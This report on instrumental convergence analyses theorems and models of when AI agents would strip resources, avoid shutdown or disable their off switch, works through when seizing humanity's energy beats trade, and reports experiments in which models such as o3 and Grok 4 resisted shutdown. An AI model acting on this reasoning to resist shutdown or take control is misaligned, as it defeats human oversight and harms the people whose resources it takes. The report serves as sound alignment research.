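Agents have a stronger reason to work slowly than to start late. In realistic designs for reversible computers, each operation produces less entropy if it takes longer. But errors build up with time, so some intermediate speed is best, and an agent short of negentropy should work at that speed whenever it starts.

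The closest thing to an answer from the aestivation paper's side came in a mailing-list exchange before the criticism was published. When Hanson (2014), in *for the fermi paradox fans*, raised the negentropy objection, Sandberg asked whether making a bit of negentropy doesn't itself take kT ln 2 of energy at the current temperature. Hanson answered that energy is conserved, and that the limited resource is free energy, the part that can do work. The aestivation paper keeps a version of Sandberg's point, that an agent would have to do work to create a store of order unless it found one ready-made. Bennett and colleagues reply, in effect, that the universe is full of ready-made stores.

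The criticism refutes the claim that every advanced agent should wait. An agent that has to release its waste heat into space still has a reason to wait, because for each unit of heat it releases now, it gives up a larger gain later. Bennett and colleagues also leave open whether waiting would be worthwhile in a more realistic model of the distant future, when the background radiation may be too thin to carry heat away fast enough to be useful.

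### Which strategies survive discounting

Waiting t years for a G-fold gain is worthwhile only if ln G is greater than ρt, where ρ is the annual discount rate. If Sandberg and colleagues are right about the physics, waiting a trillion years for a 10³⁰-fold gain requires a discount rate below about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ a year (calculated here). With their own date of 1.4 trillion years, the rate must be below about 5 × 10⁻¹¹.

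A shorter wait doesn't help an agent whose discount rate is too high for the longer one. The background cools at a nearly constant percentage rate, so waiting for the cold is worthwhile only if the discount rate is below the rate of cooling. This is the growth threshold from the previous section, with cooling in place of growth. Waiting 270 billion years for 10⁻⁸ K multiplies the number of erasures by about 270 million and again requires a discount rate below about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ per year.

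At that rate, a reward loses half its weight every 10 billion years. A constant one-in-14-billion chance of being destroyed each year has the same effect. Sandberg and colleagues offer two reasons why an advanced civilisation might discount so little. It may have removed nearly all the dangers it faces, and it could switch itself off while it waits. If it discounts by the time it experiences, a trillion years of sleep doesn't reduce the weight it gives a later reward. Sleep doesn't remove the risk of destruction, so the second reason applies only to pure time preference. To reduce the risk, they suggest slowly adding backup copies, which can give a system some chance of lasting indefinitely if physical limits such as the decay of matter are ignored.

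A single uncertain event matters much less than a risk that recurs every year. A commenter in the online discussion *In physical eschatology is aestivation a sound strategy* objects that accelerating expansion may tear the universe apart in about 20 billion years, but even if the chance of that is 99%, the expected gain from waiting is still 10²⁸. An agent that values every computation equally would wait, although one whose utility has a ceiling might not. The commenter's other objection, that an agent may need the results of its computing early to influence what happens next, is harder to answer.

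Settling new places can be worthwhile at much higher discount rates than waiting for the universe to cool. The table, calculated for this report, compares the energy needed to launch two of Armstrong and Sandberg's 15-tonne probes at 80% of light speed with the energy gained, which is a third of the destination's starlight from settlement onward. The agent values each unit of energy equally and uses it where it finds it.

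| Strategy | Years before the benefit | Highest discount rate at which it pays (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Settle a sun-like star 5 light years away | 37 | 0.75 |
| Settle a large galaxy 2.5 million light years away | 3.3 million | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Launch now towards a galaxy 30 billion years' travel away | 30 billion | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Wait for the background to cool | 1 trillion | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The settlement figures leave out the risk of failure and all resources used except launch energy. For the two galaxies this hardly matters, because even using a million times more resources would lower the rates by only about a fifth. Having to bring the energy home matters more, since it roughly doubles the wait and halves the rate.

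The third row applies to a single direct journey. By Ord's estimate, about half of all reachable galaxies would take at least that long to reach. But an agent can also spread in short steps, with each settlement launching probes to the next, so spreading across the universe may not require extraordinary patience. Since a step that is worthwhile now stays worthwhile later if it takes the same time, the longest gap the agent has to cross matters more than the total distance.

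An agent that discounts the future at 0.1% a year, the rate the Stern Review used for climate policy, would spread through the Milky Way star by star. That rate is about 50 times too high to justify crossing to a galaxy 2.5 million light years away, and about 14 million times too high to justify waiting for the universe to cool.

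## Why an agent takes resources from places it does not care about

An agent that spreads from star to star reaches many places whose condition doesn't matter to its goal. The bolt machine, for instance, may come to a planet covered in forest. It doesn't care whether the forest stands, but it can use the energy in the wood to make bolts. Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model of this situation to test Omohundro's and Bostrom's claim that agents with very different goals would all gather resources. The philosopher Thorstad (2026) notes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that most later theorems on the subject build on a different model, by Turner and colleagues.

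### Regions, resources and lunches

The model's universe has a finite number of regions. At each step the agent chooses an action for every region, and the action and the region's current state determine the region's next state. Some actions need resources, which the agent must assign to the region for that step. An action may consume resources, return them or produce new ones. Resources can include technologies and whatever the agent needs to travel to a distant region.

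The agent gives each region a utility that depends on the region's final state, and adds these up. It is indifferent to a region if every state of that region has the same utility. Regions affect one another only through the agent's resources, so the only reason to act in an indifferent region is to get resources for use elsewhere. Three terms describe what the agent can do there:

- A null action yields no resources beyond those the agent put into it.
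- A free lunch is a series of actions in one region that needs nothing from elsewhere and yields something new.
- A cheap lunch may need resources from elsewhere, but every action in it gives back all it was lent, and at least one yields something more.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example of a "cheap lunch", since panels eventually return the energy used to build them. Taken literally, their definition excludes panels, because the agent doesn't recover that energy in the same step it uses it. The definition does include a drill that the agent borrows, uses to reach oil and then returns, so the theorems cover borrowing. They cover investments like the bolt machine's collectors only if one treats building the collectors and recovering the energy as a single long step, during which no other region needs that energy.

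### The three theorems

By Theorem 1, if an agent has a best strategy that leaves enough resources idle for a cheap lunch in a region it is indifferent to, then some best strategy takes resources from that region. The proof adds the lunch to the original strategy. Because the lunch returns whatever it borrows, the agent still has the resources for its actions everywhere else, and all the other regions end in the same state. The indifferent region's state doesn't affect utility, so total utility is unchanged. This shows only that the agent loses nothing by taking the resources. A free lunch borrows nothing, so it can be added to any strategy, and the result then holds whatever the agent values in the other regions.

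Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the agent must take resources from a region it is indifferent to. Let u be the most utility it can get from the other regions without that region's resources. If a cheap lunch in the indifferent region would provide the resources for a plan that yields more than u, every best strategy takes something from the region. This is because a strategy that takes nothing yields at most u, and using the cheap lunch to carry out the plan yields more.

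Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares about the region to a limited extent. Let Δu be the difference in utility between the region's best and worst states. If the plan is worth more than u + Δu, the agent still takes something, because the gain elsewhere would outweigh even a fall from the best state to the worst. Suppose the machine values a flourishing forest at 50 bolts more than a ruined one. If the wood would let it make 60 extra bolts, it takes wood. If the wood would yield only 40, the theorem doesn't apply, but the machine might still take some if it could do so without much damage.

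Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that readers who already accept Omohundro's argument will find these theorems trivial. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, agrees that they are unsurprising, giving the example that he cares little for coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. He objects that fears of catastrophe depend on how much an agent takes, which the theorems don't establish, since removing a single twig counts as a non-null action.

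### The Bit Universe

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's worked example, the Bit Universe, each region has m bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. At each step the agent can burn one bit in each region, which permanently turns a 0 or a 1 into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also flip one bit in each region, from 0 to 1 or back, which uses one unit. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, with each region's count multiplied by a weight.

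Suppose the agent gives region h no weight and every other region some weight, and the other regions together contain at least m 0s. Then every best strategy burns all the bits in h, or all but one. To see why, suppose a strategy leaves two bits of h unburnt.

1. If a 0 remains in another region, the agent can burn one of the two bits and use the energy to flip that 0. This raises its utility, so the strategy wasn't the best.
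2. If no 0 remains elsewhere, the agent must have burned some bit outside h, because the bits it burned in h could not have paid for flipping at least m 0s. It would have done better to spare that outside bit and burn one from h instead. If the spared bit is a 0, the other unburnt bit in h pays for flipping it.

The argument holds only if the agent starts without a store of energy and the other regions offer enough uses for what h contains. If those regions held only ten 0s, the agent would need only ten units, and the rest of h could survive because the agent would have nothing left to improve.

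An agent that gives region h some weight still alters it. If two 0s remained at the end, the agent could gain by burning one to flip the other, so every best strategy leaves at most one 0. The rest of the region ends as 1s and Xs.

Suppose h has ten bits and its inhabitants like them to alternate between 0 and 1. Another region contains a hundred 0s. If that region's weight is three times h's, the agent burns all of h, because each bit it burns lets it flip a 0 in the other region to a 1, which is worth three times as much as a 1 in h. If h has the larger weight, the agent burns five bits from the other region to change h's five 0s to 1s, which also destroys the pattern (calculated for this report).

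A region's weight doesn't determine the order in which the agent burns bits. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe an agent that needs one unit of energy and can burn either a 1 in a low-weight region or a 0 in a higher-weight region. If it has no energy to flip the 0 to a 1, it burns the 0, because the 0 adds nothing to its utility unless it is flipped.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares read h as the region where people live, and expect a powerful agent to serve them badly whether or not it cares about the region. Thorstad answers that the agent's designers set the weights and could give the human region a large one, so that resources would flow into it. This would stop the agent from burning the region, but not from reshaping it. The inhabitants would keep their pattern only if the agent's utility for h rewarded alternating bits, so the designers have to get right both what the agent values there and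 how strongly. Thorstad's stronger point is that the theorems give no reason to expect designers to fail at this. Benson-Tilsen and Soares base that expectation on a separate claim, that human preferences are complicated.

### Adding a deadline

In this model, the agent acts for as many steps as it likes and then halts, and only the final state counts. It gains nothing by hurrying, so a plan for gaining resources that takes a million years is as good as one that takes a day. The agent would also be willing to wreck a region it values if it could restore the region before halting.

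Now suppose the agent must halt after k steps. It values one region, which starts as 100 zeros, and is indifferent to another, h, which has 100 unburnt bits. It starts with no energy and can spend energy only from the step after it gains it, so at the first step it can burn but not flip. From the second step it can flip one bit per step, so the region it values ends with k − 1 bits set to 1, up to 100.

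Those flips need k − 1 units of energy, which the agent can get by burning k − 1 bits of h. It can also burn 0s in the valued region that it has no time to flip, since 0s are worth nothing to it. Its best plans therefore differ in how much of h they burn. The table gives the range, calculated for this report.

| Steps allowed | Bits set to 1 | Bits of h burned | Bits of h left intact |
|---|---|---|---|
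| 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 99 to 100 |
| 11 | 10 | 0 to 11 | 89 to 100 |
| 51 | 50 | 0 to 51 | 49 to 100 |
| 76 | 75 | 50 to 76 | 24 to 50 |
| 101 or more | 100 | 100 | 0 |

With up to 51 steps, the agent does not need to touch h, although its goal does not rule this out. With more than 51, it must burn part of h, and with 101 it must burn everything. The upper figures include a burn at the last step, which provides energy too late to use.

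The deadline protects h only because the agent is slow. If the agent could burn and flip ten bits per region at each step, it would strip h completely in 11 steps instead of 101. With no speed limit, it would need only two steps, one to burn everything and one to flip everything (worked out here). A deadline that restrains a weak agent may therefore fail to restrain a more capable one.

With a fixed deadline, discounting the final state changes none of these figures, just as it left the bolt machine's final-state plans unchanged. But suppose the agent chooses when to halt, and its utility is multiplied by γ for each step it takes. Another flip raises the number of 1s from n to n + 1 but takes a step, so it is worthwhile only while n is below γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.97, the agent halts when the number of 1s reaches 33, and at least 66 bits of h survive. If the valued region had started with fifty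 1s and fifty 0s, the agent would halt at once and take nothing (worked out here).

### Abundance elsewhere

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an agent will strip a region if doing so yields more resources than it uses up, however much the agent gets from other places. People often expect powerful agents to leave them alone because the rest of the universe has so much more energy, but on this argument the agent can take both. The paper estimates that a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and that the plants and other living matter on it hold about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy, as much as ten days of sunlight.

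In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to an agent that surrounds the sun with collectors. The agent would lose less than one part in two billion of its energy by leaving a gap to light the Earth. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77. Arnault would hardly miss the money, but he would still need a reason to give it away.

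This reply assumes that the agent can act in every region at every step. If it had only a few machines and a deadline, time spent on a poor region would be taken from a richer one, so it might never use the poor one. Machines that copy themselves make poor regions less likely to be spared, because the agent soon has enough machines for every region. The essay *but why would the ai kill us* adds a reason to take even small amounts quickly. Energy from living things could speed up the agent's first steps and so let it reach galaxies that would otherwise pass out of range.

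### Trade or seizure

Other writers have argued that trade is also useful for almost any goal, so capable agents would cooperate. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent trades only while trade brings it more than force or any other method would. They think this favours trade with people while a machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole, but not after it gains a decisive advantage.

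The usual counterargument is comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. The forum post *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example. A person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video. A machine needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person trades a video for two hamburgers, the person gets two hamburgers for the energy it would take to make one, and the machine gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. But the machine could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules the person spent on one.

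According to the post, if the person could make 100 videos a day and the universe lasted only a day, the machine would try to seize the person's energy even with one chance in 50,000 of success. This estimate leaves out the trade the machine would lose if it failed. A day of trade saves the machine 1,000 joules, enough for 50 videos, while a day's seized energy would make 50,000 videos. If a failed attempt ends the trade, the chance of success must exceed one in 1,000 for the attempt to be worthwhile (calculated for this report).

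A longer future multiplies the gains from trade as well as those from seizure, so the chance of success needed to justify seizure never falls below one in 1,000, although the post suggests that it keeps falling. A longer future does make the one-off losses from a conflict matter less, so an agent that would trade over a short horizon may attempt seizure over a long one if its odds are above that threshold. Suppose the machine loses 5,000 videos by attempting seizure, whether or not it succeeds. With a 1% chance of success, it prefers to trade if it has 11 days left and to attempt seizure if it has 12. With a chance below 0.1%, it trades however long the future is (calculated for this report).

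Salib and Goldstein (2026) make the best case for trade in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They propose giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts, and argue that the gains from many small exchanges would then exceed what either side could win by attacking the other. These gains can last even after machines surpass people at every task, as long as human work doesn't use up the resource that limits the machines. People can live without computer chips, so a machine short of chips may pay them to maintain its servers. But people need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that a machine short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let them starve. The bolt machine is limited only by energy, so their argument implies that it would seize the supply.

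### Limits of the model

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model ignores the computation an agent needs to find the best strategy. Real programs must use approximations, and may never find a way to strip a region of its resources even if one exists. The agent also stands outside the universe it acts on, so nothing can damage it unless the modeller adds a special rule, such as one that removes all its useful actions when a region enters a certain state. The theorems therefore offer little support for the other half of Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument, that agents protect themselves.

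Rivals appear only as parts of regions, and the agent knows in advance how they will respond. The outcome of every action is also certain, so an attempt to take resources can never fail unexpectedly. In the hamburger example, the chance of failure made trade the better choice.

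## How the discount factor changes what most goals favour

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems apply to one goal at a time and leave out any danger to the agent. Turner and colleagues study an agent that can be shut down, and ask which actions are best for most of the goals it might have. Their agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards, so the answer can depend on the discount factor γ.

### From visits to POWER

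The main example has eight states, and the agent's reward at each step depends only on the state it is in. From the start it can shut down, enter a left room or enter a right room, and it can never go back. Shutdown is a single state with no exit. Each room has an entrance, with a lower state and an upper state beyond it. In the right room the agent can stay in either of these or move between them. In the left room it can stay only in the lower state, and must return there one step after visiting the upper one.

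The theory describes each policy by its visit distribution, which lists how often the policy visits each state, with a visit after t steps counting as γᵗ. At γ = 0.9, staying in the lower left state forever counts as 10 visits to it. Alternating between the two left states counts as about 5.3 visits to the lower one and 4.7 to the upper. From shutdown, the only available visit distribution is 10 visits to shutdown. A policy's value is the sum of each state's visits multiplied by its reward, so the visit distributions available from a state describe all the agent's options there, whatever the rewards are. Some options never matter. In the right room, for example, alternating is never better than staying in whichever state has the higher reward.

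Turner and colleagues then measure how useful a state is across many goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the most discounted reward the agent can get from state s onward, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over a chosen probability distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The factor in front converts a discounted total into an average per step, so a state has a POWER of 1 if the agent could earn 1 at each later step under every reward function.

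Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Shutdown then has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. From the lower right state the agent can have the better of two states and keep it, so the POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. Neither figure depends on γ. For the lower left state, the POWER is

(2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ),

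which falls from 2/3 at γ = 0 to 7/12 at γ = 1. A short-sighted agent counts only the next step, when it can have the better of the two left states. A patient agent also counts the steps after that, when it can't stay in the upper state.

### What "most" means

POWER depends on the chosen distribution of goals. If every goal in the distribution rewarded only shutdown, shutdown would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues avoid choosing a distribution by comparing each reward function with its permutations, which reassign the same rewards to different states. A claim holds for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations support the claim as support the opposite, so an exact tie also counts as "most".

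Suppose one state has a reward of 1 and the others have 0. This reward function has eight permutations. For any γ strictly between 0 and 1, going left is the best first move in three of them, going right in three and shutting down in one. In the eighth, the reward is on the starting state and all three moves are equally good. Now suppose one state has a reward of 0 and the others have 1. Going right is better than going left in two permutations, worse in one and equally good in five. Both counts were made for this report.

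The permutations that favour left can never outnumber those that favour right. The right room offers everything the left room does and also lets the agent stay in the upper state. If a reward function makes left better than right, swapping the rewards of matching states in the two rooms makes right better than left. Each permutation that favours left is therefore paired with a different one that favours right.

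### How often shutdown is best

The table shows how γ affects the example when rewards are independent and uniform. The shares in the last column are worked out here.

| γ | POWER of the lower left state | Share of reward functions for which shutdown is best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.611 | 32% |
| 0.9 | 0.588 | 26% |
| 1 | 0.583 | 24% |

At γ = 0 the agent compares only the three states it can enter next, and each has a one-in-three chance of having the highest reward. At γ = 1 it compares long-run averages. Shutdown is then best if its average is higher than that of both resting states in the right room and the better of resting and alternating in the left room. This is true for 113 out of 480 reward functions, or about 24%, while going right is best for 47% and going left for 29%.

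Larger environments can widen the gap. If the two rooms contained 999 states where the agent could stay, shutdown would be best for one reward function in 1,000 at γ = 1, but for one in three at γ = 0 (calculated for this report). How often shutdown is best depends on the number of states one step away for a short-sighted agent, and on the number of states where it can eventually stay for a fully patient one.

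For values of γ in between, distance matters too. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of 0.9 per step, and a state that gives 1 per step lies at the end of a path that gives 0.5 per step. An agent with γ = 0.9 will avoid shutdown to reach that state if the path is at most two steps long. With γ = 0.99 it will take a path of up to 22 steps, and with γ = 1 a path of any length (calculated for this report).

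### Which results hold at every discount factor

Two of Turner and colleagues' results hold at every γ from 0 to 1. By Proposition 6.6, if the visit distributions available from one state include a relabelled copy of all those worth considering from another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most distributions of reward functions. By Proposition 6.9, if two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and the options after the first include a relabelled copy of the options after the second, the first action tends to lead to more POWER and to be optimal.

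Proposition 6.9 requires the copy to be exact, including its timing. A one-step corridor before the right room makes every visit there happen one step later than the matching visit in the left room. Relabelling states can't remove this delay, so the proposition no longer applies, even if the right room is much larger.

The other results, Proposition 6.12, Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14, avoid this problem by setting γ to 1. The agent then maximises its average reward over an endless future, and a delay of any fixed length does not change that average. Only the cycles the agent can end up in matter, including states where it stays forever. States that give access to a larger set of cycles tend to have more POWER, and optimal policies tend to end up in larger sets of cycles.

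An agent maximising average reward therefore tends not to settle permanently in any one state if it has others to choose from. It may still pass through that state, as a robot may cross the middle of a room even if it is unlikely to stop there for good. But an agent can't leave shutdown once it enters, so it tends not to enter it at all. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game *Pac-Man*, in which being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while survival leaves thousands of possible cycles. For most reward functions on the game's states, including many unrelated to its usual score, the best policy avoids being caught immediately.

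These results extend only partly to agents that discount. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues don't say how close γ must be, and they leave open whether the same is true of how often an action is optimal. They conjecture that when γ is near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but their environments contain no resources of the kind in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model.

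An action that leads to a state with more POWER isn't always better, either. In another of their examples, with γ = 1 and uniform rewards, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the second action is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions. Every place where the agent could settle after the second action is also reachable after the first, but for most goals the first is a detour. POWER is an average, so large gains for a few goals can outweigh small losses for many.

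POWER also assumes that the agent can find the best policy for any goal. Turner and colleagues consider an agent in an environment with five final states. The agent doesn't know which two actions, out of an astronomical number, lead to two of those states. If it can reach only the other three, its usable POWER is 3/4, compared with 5/6 for an agent that can reach all five (calculated for this report with uniform rewards and γ = 1). Such an agent may do better to move to a state with a few options it knows how to use than to one with many options it will never find.

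### POWER in mazes

Researchers have computed POWER for single agents in small grid mazes, where the agent can stay put or move to a neighbouring cell at each step. They sampled reward functions with independent, uniformly distributed rewards and used the best policy for each one.

At γ = 0.01, junctions have the most POWER, corridor cells have less, and dead ends have the least. A junction's location in the maze hardly matters, because POWER at such a low γ is close to the average of the best reward available at the next step. By this report's calculation, that average is about 2/3 at a dead end (where the agent can stay or go back), 3/4 in a corridor and 4/5 at a three-way junction.

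At γ = 0.99, POWER is concentrated in a few central cells. Two junctions in the maze offer the same number of immediate moves, but the agent needs at least 10 steps to reach the far corner from one of them, while it can reach any cell within 7 steps from the other. The short-sighted agent has about equal POWER at both junctions, and the far-sighted agent has more at the central one. The same pattern appeared in an irregular maze with 220 cells.

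The maps of these mazes can make the effect look larger than it is, because each map scales its colours from the lowest POWER in the maze to the highest. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, neighbouring cells can differ by no more than 0.01, and cells ten steps apart by no more than 0.1 (worked out here). A patient agent in the wrong part of a maze loses only the few steps it takes to get somewhere better, but it can lose much more from a move it can't reverse, such as shutdown.

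The researchers suggest that if POWER is concentrated in a few places, several far-sighted agents might compete for them, but a maze with one agent can't test this.

### What avoiding shutdown is worth

The theorems count the goals for which avoiding shutdown is best, but they don't measure how much an agent would give up to avoid it. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models a machine that earns a reward of 1 at each step it runs. People shut it down with probability p at each step. At any time, the machine can remove this risk for good by disabling the off switch or overpowering its operators. If it does, it incurs a penalty of C and forgoes the reward for that step.

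If the machine leaves things as they are, its expected total is 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)). If it acts at once, its total is γ/(1 − γ) − C. With p = 1% and γ = 0.99, the machine gets about 50 by leaving things as they are and 99 − C by acting, so acting is worthwhile if C is less than about 49 steps' reward. At γ = 0.9, the totals are 9.2 and 9 − C, so acting isn't worthwhile even if C is zero.

When C, the reward given up by acting, is zero, acting is worthwhile only if the discount factor γ is above 1/(1 + √p), where p is the risk at each step. This threshold is 0.909 for a 1% risk and 0.990 for a 0.01% risk. If acting means giving up ten steps' reward, the threshold for a 1% risk rises to about 0.975. The model assumes that acting always succeeds. If a failed attempt led to immediate shutdown, a machine with γ = 0.99 facing a 1% risk would need a chance of success above about 51% for acting to be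 worthwhile, even with C at zero. All these figures are calculated from Saklakov's formulas.

Saklakov describes Turner and colleagues' result as showing that agents avoid shutdown for "almost any reward function", which is stronger than what they proved. They use "most" to mean only that at least as many permutations favour one side as the other. In their small environment, shutdown is best for about a quarter of reward functions even at γ = 1.

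Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can prevent someone from pressing its shutdown button, leave the button alone or press it itself. The theorem shows, without counting goals, that under six assumptions the agent prevents the press if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and presses the button if it prefers what it expects to happen after shutdown. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has interfered with the button. This rules out a cost like Saklakov's C, which keeps many impatient agents from acting.

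### From keeping options open to taking control

Thorstad raises three objections to using Turner and colleagues' theorems as evidence that AI systems will disempower humanity. The first, which he calls premise shifting, is that the theorems support a different claim from the one the argument needs. They may show that an agent that already wants something harmful will resist being stopped, but they don't show that many agents will want control over people. POWER means being well placed to achieve one's own goals, whatever they are, so even an agent that wants to save whales can seek it.

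Thorstad's objection is correct about the theorems themselves, since their link to resources is a conjecture. Benson-Tilsen and Soares fill part of this gap by showing that most goals in their Bit Universe lead an agent to strip resources from regions it doesn't care about. But their agent values only the final state, so their result doesn't prove the link for an agent that discounts its rewards.

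Thorstad adds that agents can have several goals at once. Money would help him achieve many of his, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. To predict that an agent will seize control, one has to know how heavily its other goals weigh against doing so.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers an agent whose desires we know nothing about and treat as randomly chosen. In a one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, such an agent is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, so there is no general tendency towards survival or resources. But when one choice leads to others, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that allow more choices later.

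In Gallow's example, an agent can take each day's prize and stop, or wait for the next. The agent has random desires and no general preference for earlier prizes. With ten prizes, there is a 90% chance that the first isn't its favourite, so it will probably wait. If the prizes have independent uniform values and each day's delay multiplies a prize's value by γ, the chance that the agent waits on the first day falls to 64% at γ = 0.9 and 27% at γ = 0.5 (calculated for this report). Discounting can weaken the bias towards waiting or even reverse it.

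Gallow argues that the bias towards later choices is not a bias towards survival or control. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. A random agent will probably play, even though it may be killed, because playing opens up many more possible plans. Removing humans might also leave an agent with fewer choices, because people and machines constantly present it with new decisions.

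### The Dreamland problem

Thorstad's second objection uses the theorems to argue that optimal policies can favour harmless behaviour. It replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but can never leave. The only activity there is internal and harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, its options include a copy of those in each room, so by Proposition 6.9 entering it tends to be optimal.

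With uniformly distributed rewards and γ = 1, a Dreamland of 10 states would be the best choice for about 76% of reward functions, and one of 100 states for about 97%. At γ = 0 it would be best for only a third, because the agent compares only its first state in Dreamland with the entrances to the rooms (calculated for this report). By this way of counting, more reward functions favour entering Dreamland when the agent is more patient, just as more favour avoiding shutdown.

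Thorstad argues that either response to this is damaging. If agents would enter Dreamland, designers could easily make them harmless. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, which also undermines the argument that it will avoid shutdown.

One reply is that the number of states depends on how the agent's inputs represent the world and on what its actions do, not on how someone chooses to draw the diagram. *Pac-Man* has one "game over" state for a given final position because the program shows the player one screen. If the game had billions of distinguishable endings, and the agent could receive a different reward for each, optimal policies would tend to lose quickly.

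This reply answers the charge that the count is arbitrary, but it accepts the first of Thorstad's alternatives. It also doesn't settle how an agent would value the states it can distinguish. The figures of 76% and 97% assume that each state's reward is independent of the others. If every state in Dreamland had the same reward, Dreamland would be best for 24% of reward functions however large it was, the same share as for a single shutdown state (this report's calculation). Similar states often have similar value, so predictions for a real agent have to account for this.

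### Permutations and real agents

The third objection is that we learn little about a particular agent by permuting its reward function, because the agent pursues the goals it has. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible set of values, but not one he could easily have ended up with. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates more permutations that favour crime without making him more likely to commit one.

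Turner and colleagues recognise that some permutations may be more likely than others, and that designers try to specify good rewards. One response is to study the goals that an agent could learn from its training. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Krakovna and Kramár did this in 2023 and argued that an agent whose learned goal fits its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This set of goals is more relevant than "most permutations", but the argument still depends on which of them training tends to produce. Thorstad expects intelligent, reasonably well-trained systems to learn goals that rule out grave harm.

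Experiments on language models give some direct evidence. In one discussed by Thorstad, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three models released in 2025 (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A stronger instruction, which gave shutdown priority over all others, reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. In separate tests by a Google DeepMind team, three leading models stopped resisting once they were told exactly how to let the shutdown happen.

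Thorstad finds the initial resistance unsurprising, since shutdown would have interrupted the models' assigned task, and he notes that nothing in the experiment involved serious harm. Still, the results suggest that an agent needn't look far ahead to resist shutdown. Shutdown would only have stopped the models from doing a few more maths problems, so a model with a short horizon would have had the same reason to resist as one with a long horizon.

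### When positions can be ranked by power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the claim that most agents seek power. The agents he considers care only about final outcomes and don't discount. An agent has more power in a position from which it can bring about a wider range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes).

In the simplest case, one position offers every lottery that another does and at least one more. An agent with randomly chosen goals is then more likely to choose the first position. If the first position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is virtually certain to choose it, and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there. Tarsney argues that this applies to survival, with some idealisation, because by doing nothing, a surviving agent can usually get whatever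 would have happened after its death. It also applies to free information, which an agent can always ignore, and to resources that help with any goal.

This doesn't conflict with Gallow's Russian roulette case, because neither option in that case includes everything the other offers. Tarsney accepts that in most real choices, too, each option gives up something another would allow. He also proves that no ranking can compare every pair of positions and still predict what randomly chosen agents will tend to do.

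His proof compares two kinds of power over a fixed set of outcomes. With ten outcomes, the first lets the agent rule out any one and leaves the other nine equally likely, at about 11% each. The second lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 25% and leaves the other nine at about 8% each. An agent that would be content with anything except one disaster prefers the first, because it can rule the disaster out, while the second would leave an 8% chance of it. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 25% chance of success instead of 11%. Which kind of power random agents tend to choose therefore depends on which of these agents is more common.

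Tarsney expects the usefulness of power for most goals to be a better guide to an agent's behaviour when the agent has a realistic chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power is close to the best position possible for every goal, so most agents will want it unless getting it requires giving up a great deal or they already expect to do very well without it. The usefulness of power is a much weaker guide in a world where many agents check one another and seeking power carries large risks.

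One agent can gain power without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they will accept whatever toppings any one of them suggests. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the order. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

Adding a discount factor to Tarsney's model makes even absolute power less attractive when it takes time to gain. Suppose an agent's utilities for 100 outcomes are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Absolute power is then worth about 0.99 on average, compared with 0.67 for an immediate choice between two outcomes. Each step of delay multiplies the value of the outcome by γ, so absolute power is worth more on average than the immediate choice only if gaining it takes at most 39 steps at γ = 0.99, or 3 steps at γ = 0.9 (this report's calculation).

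## Several agents drawing on the same resources

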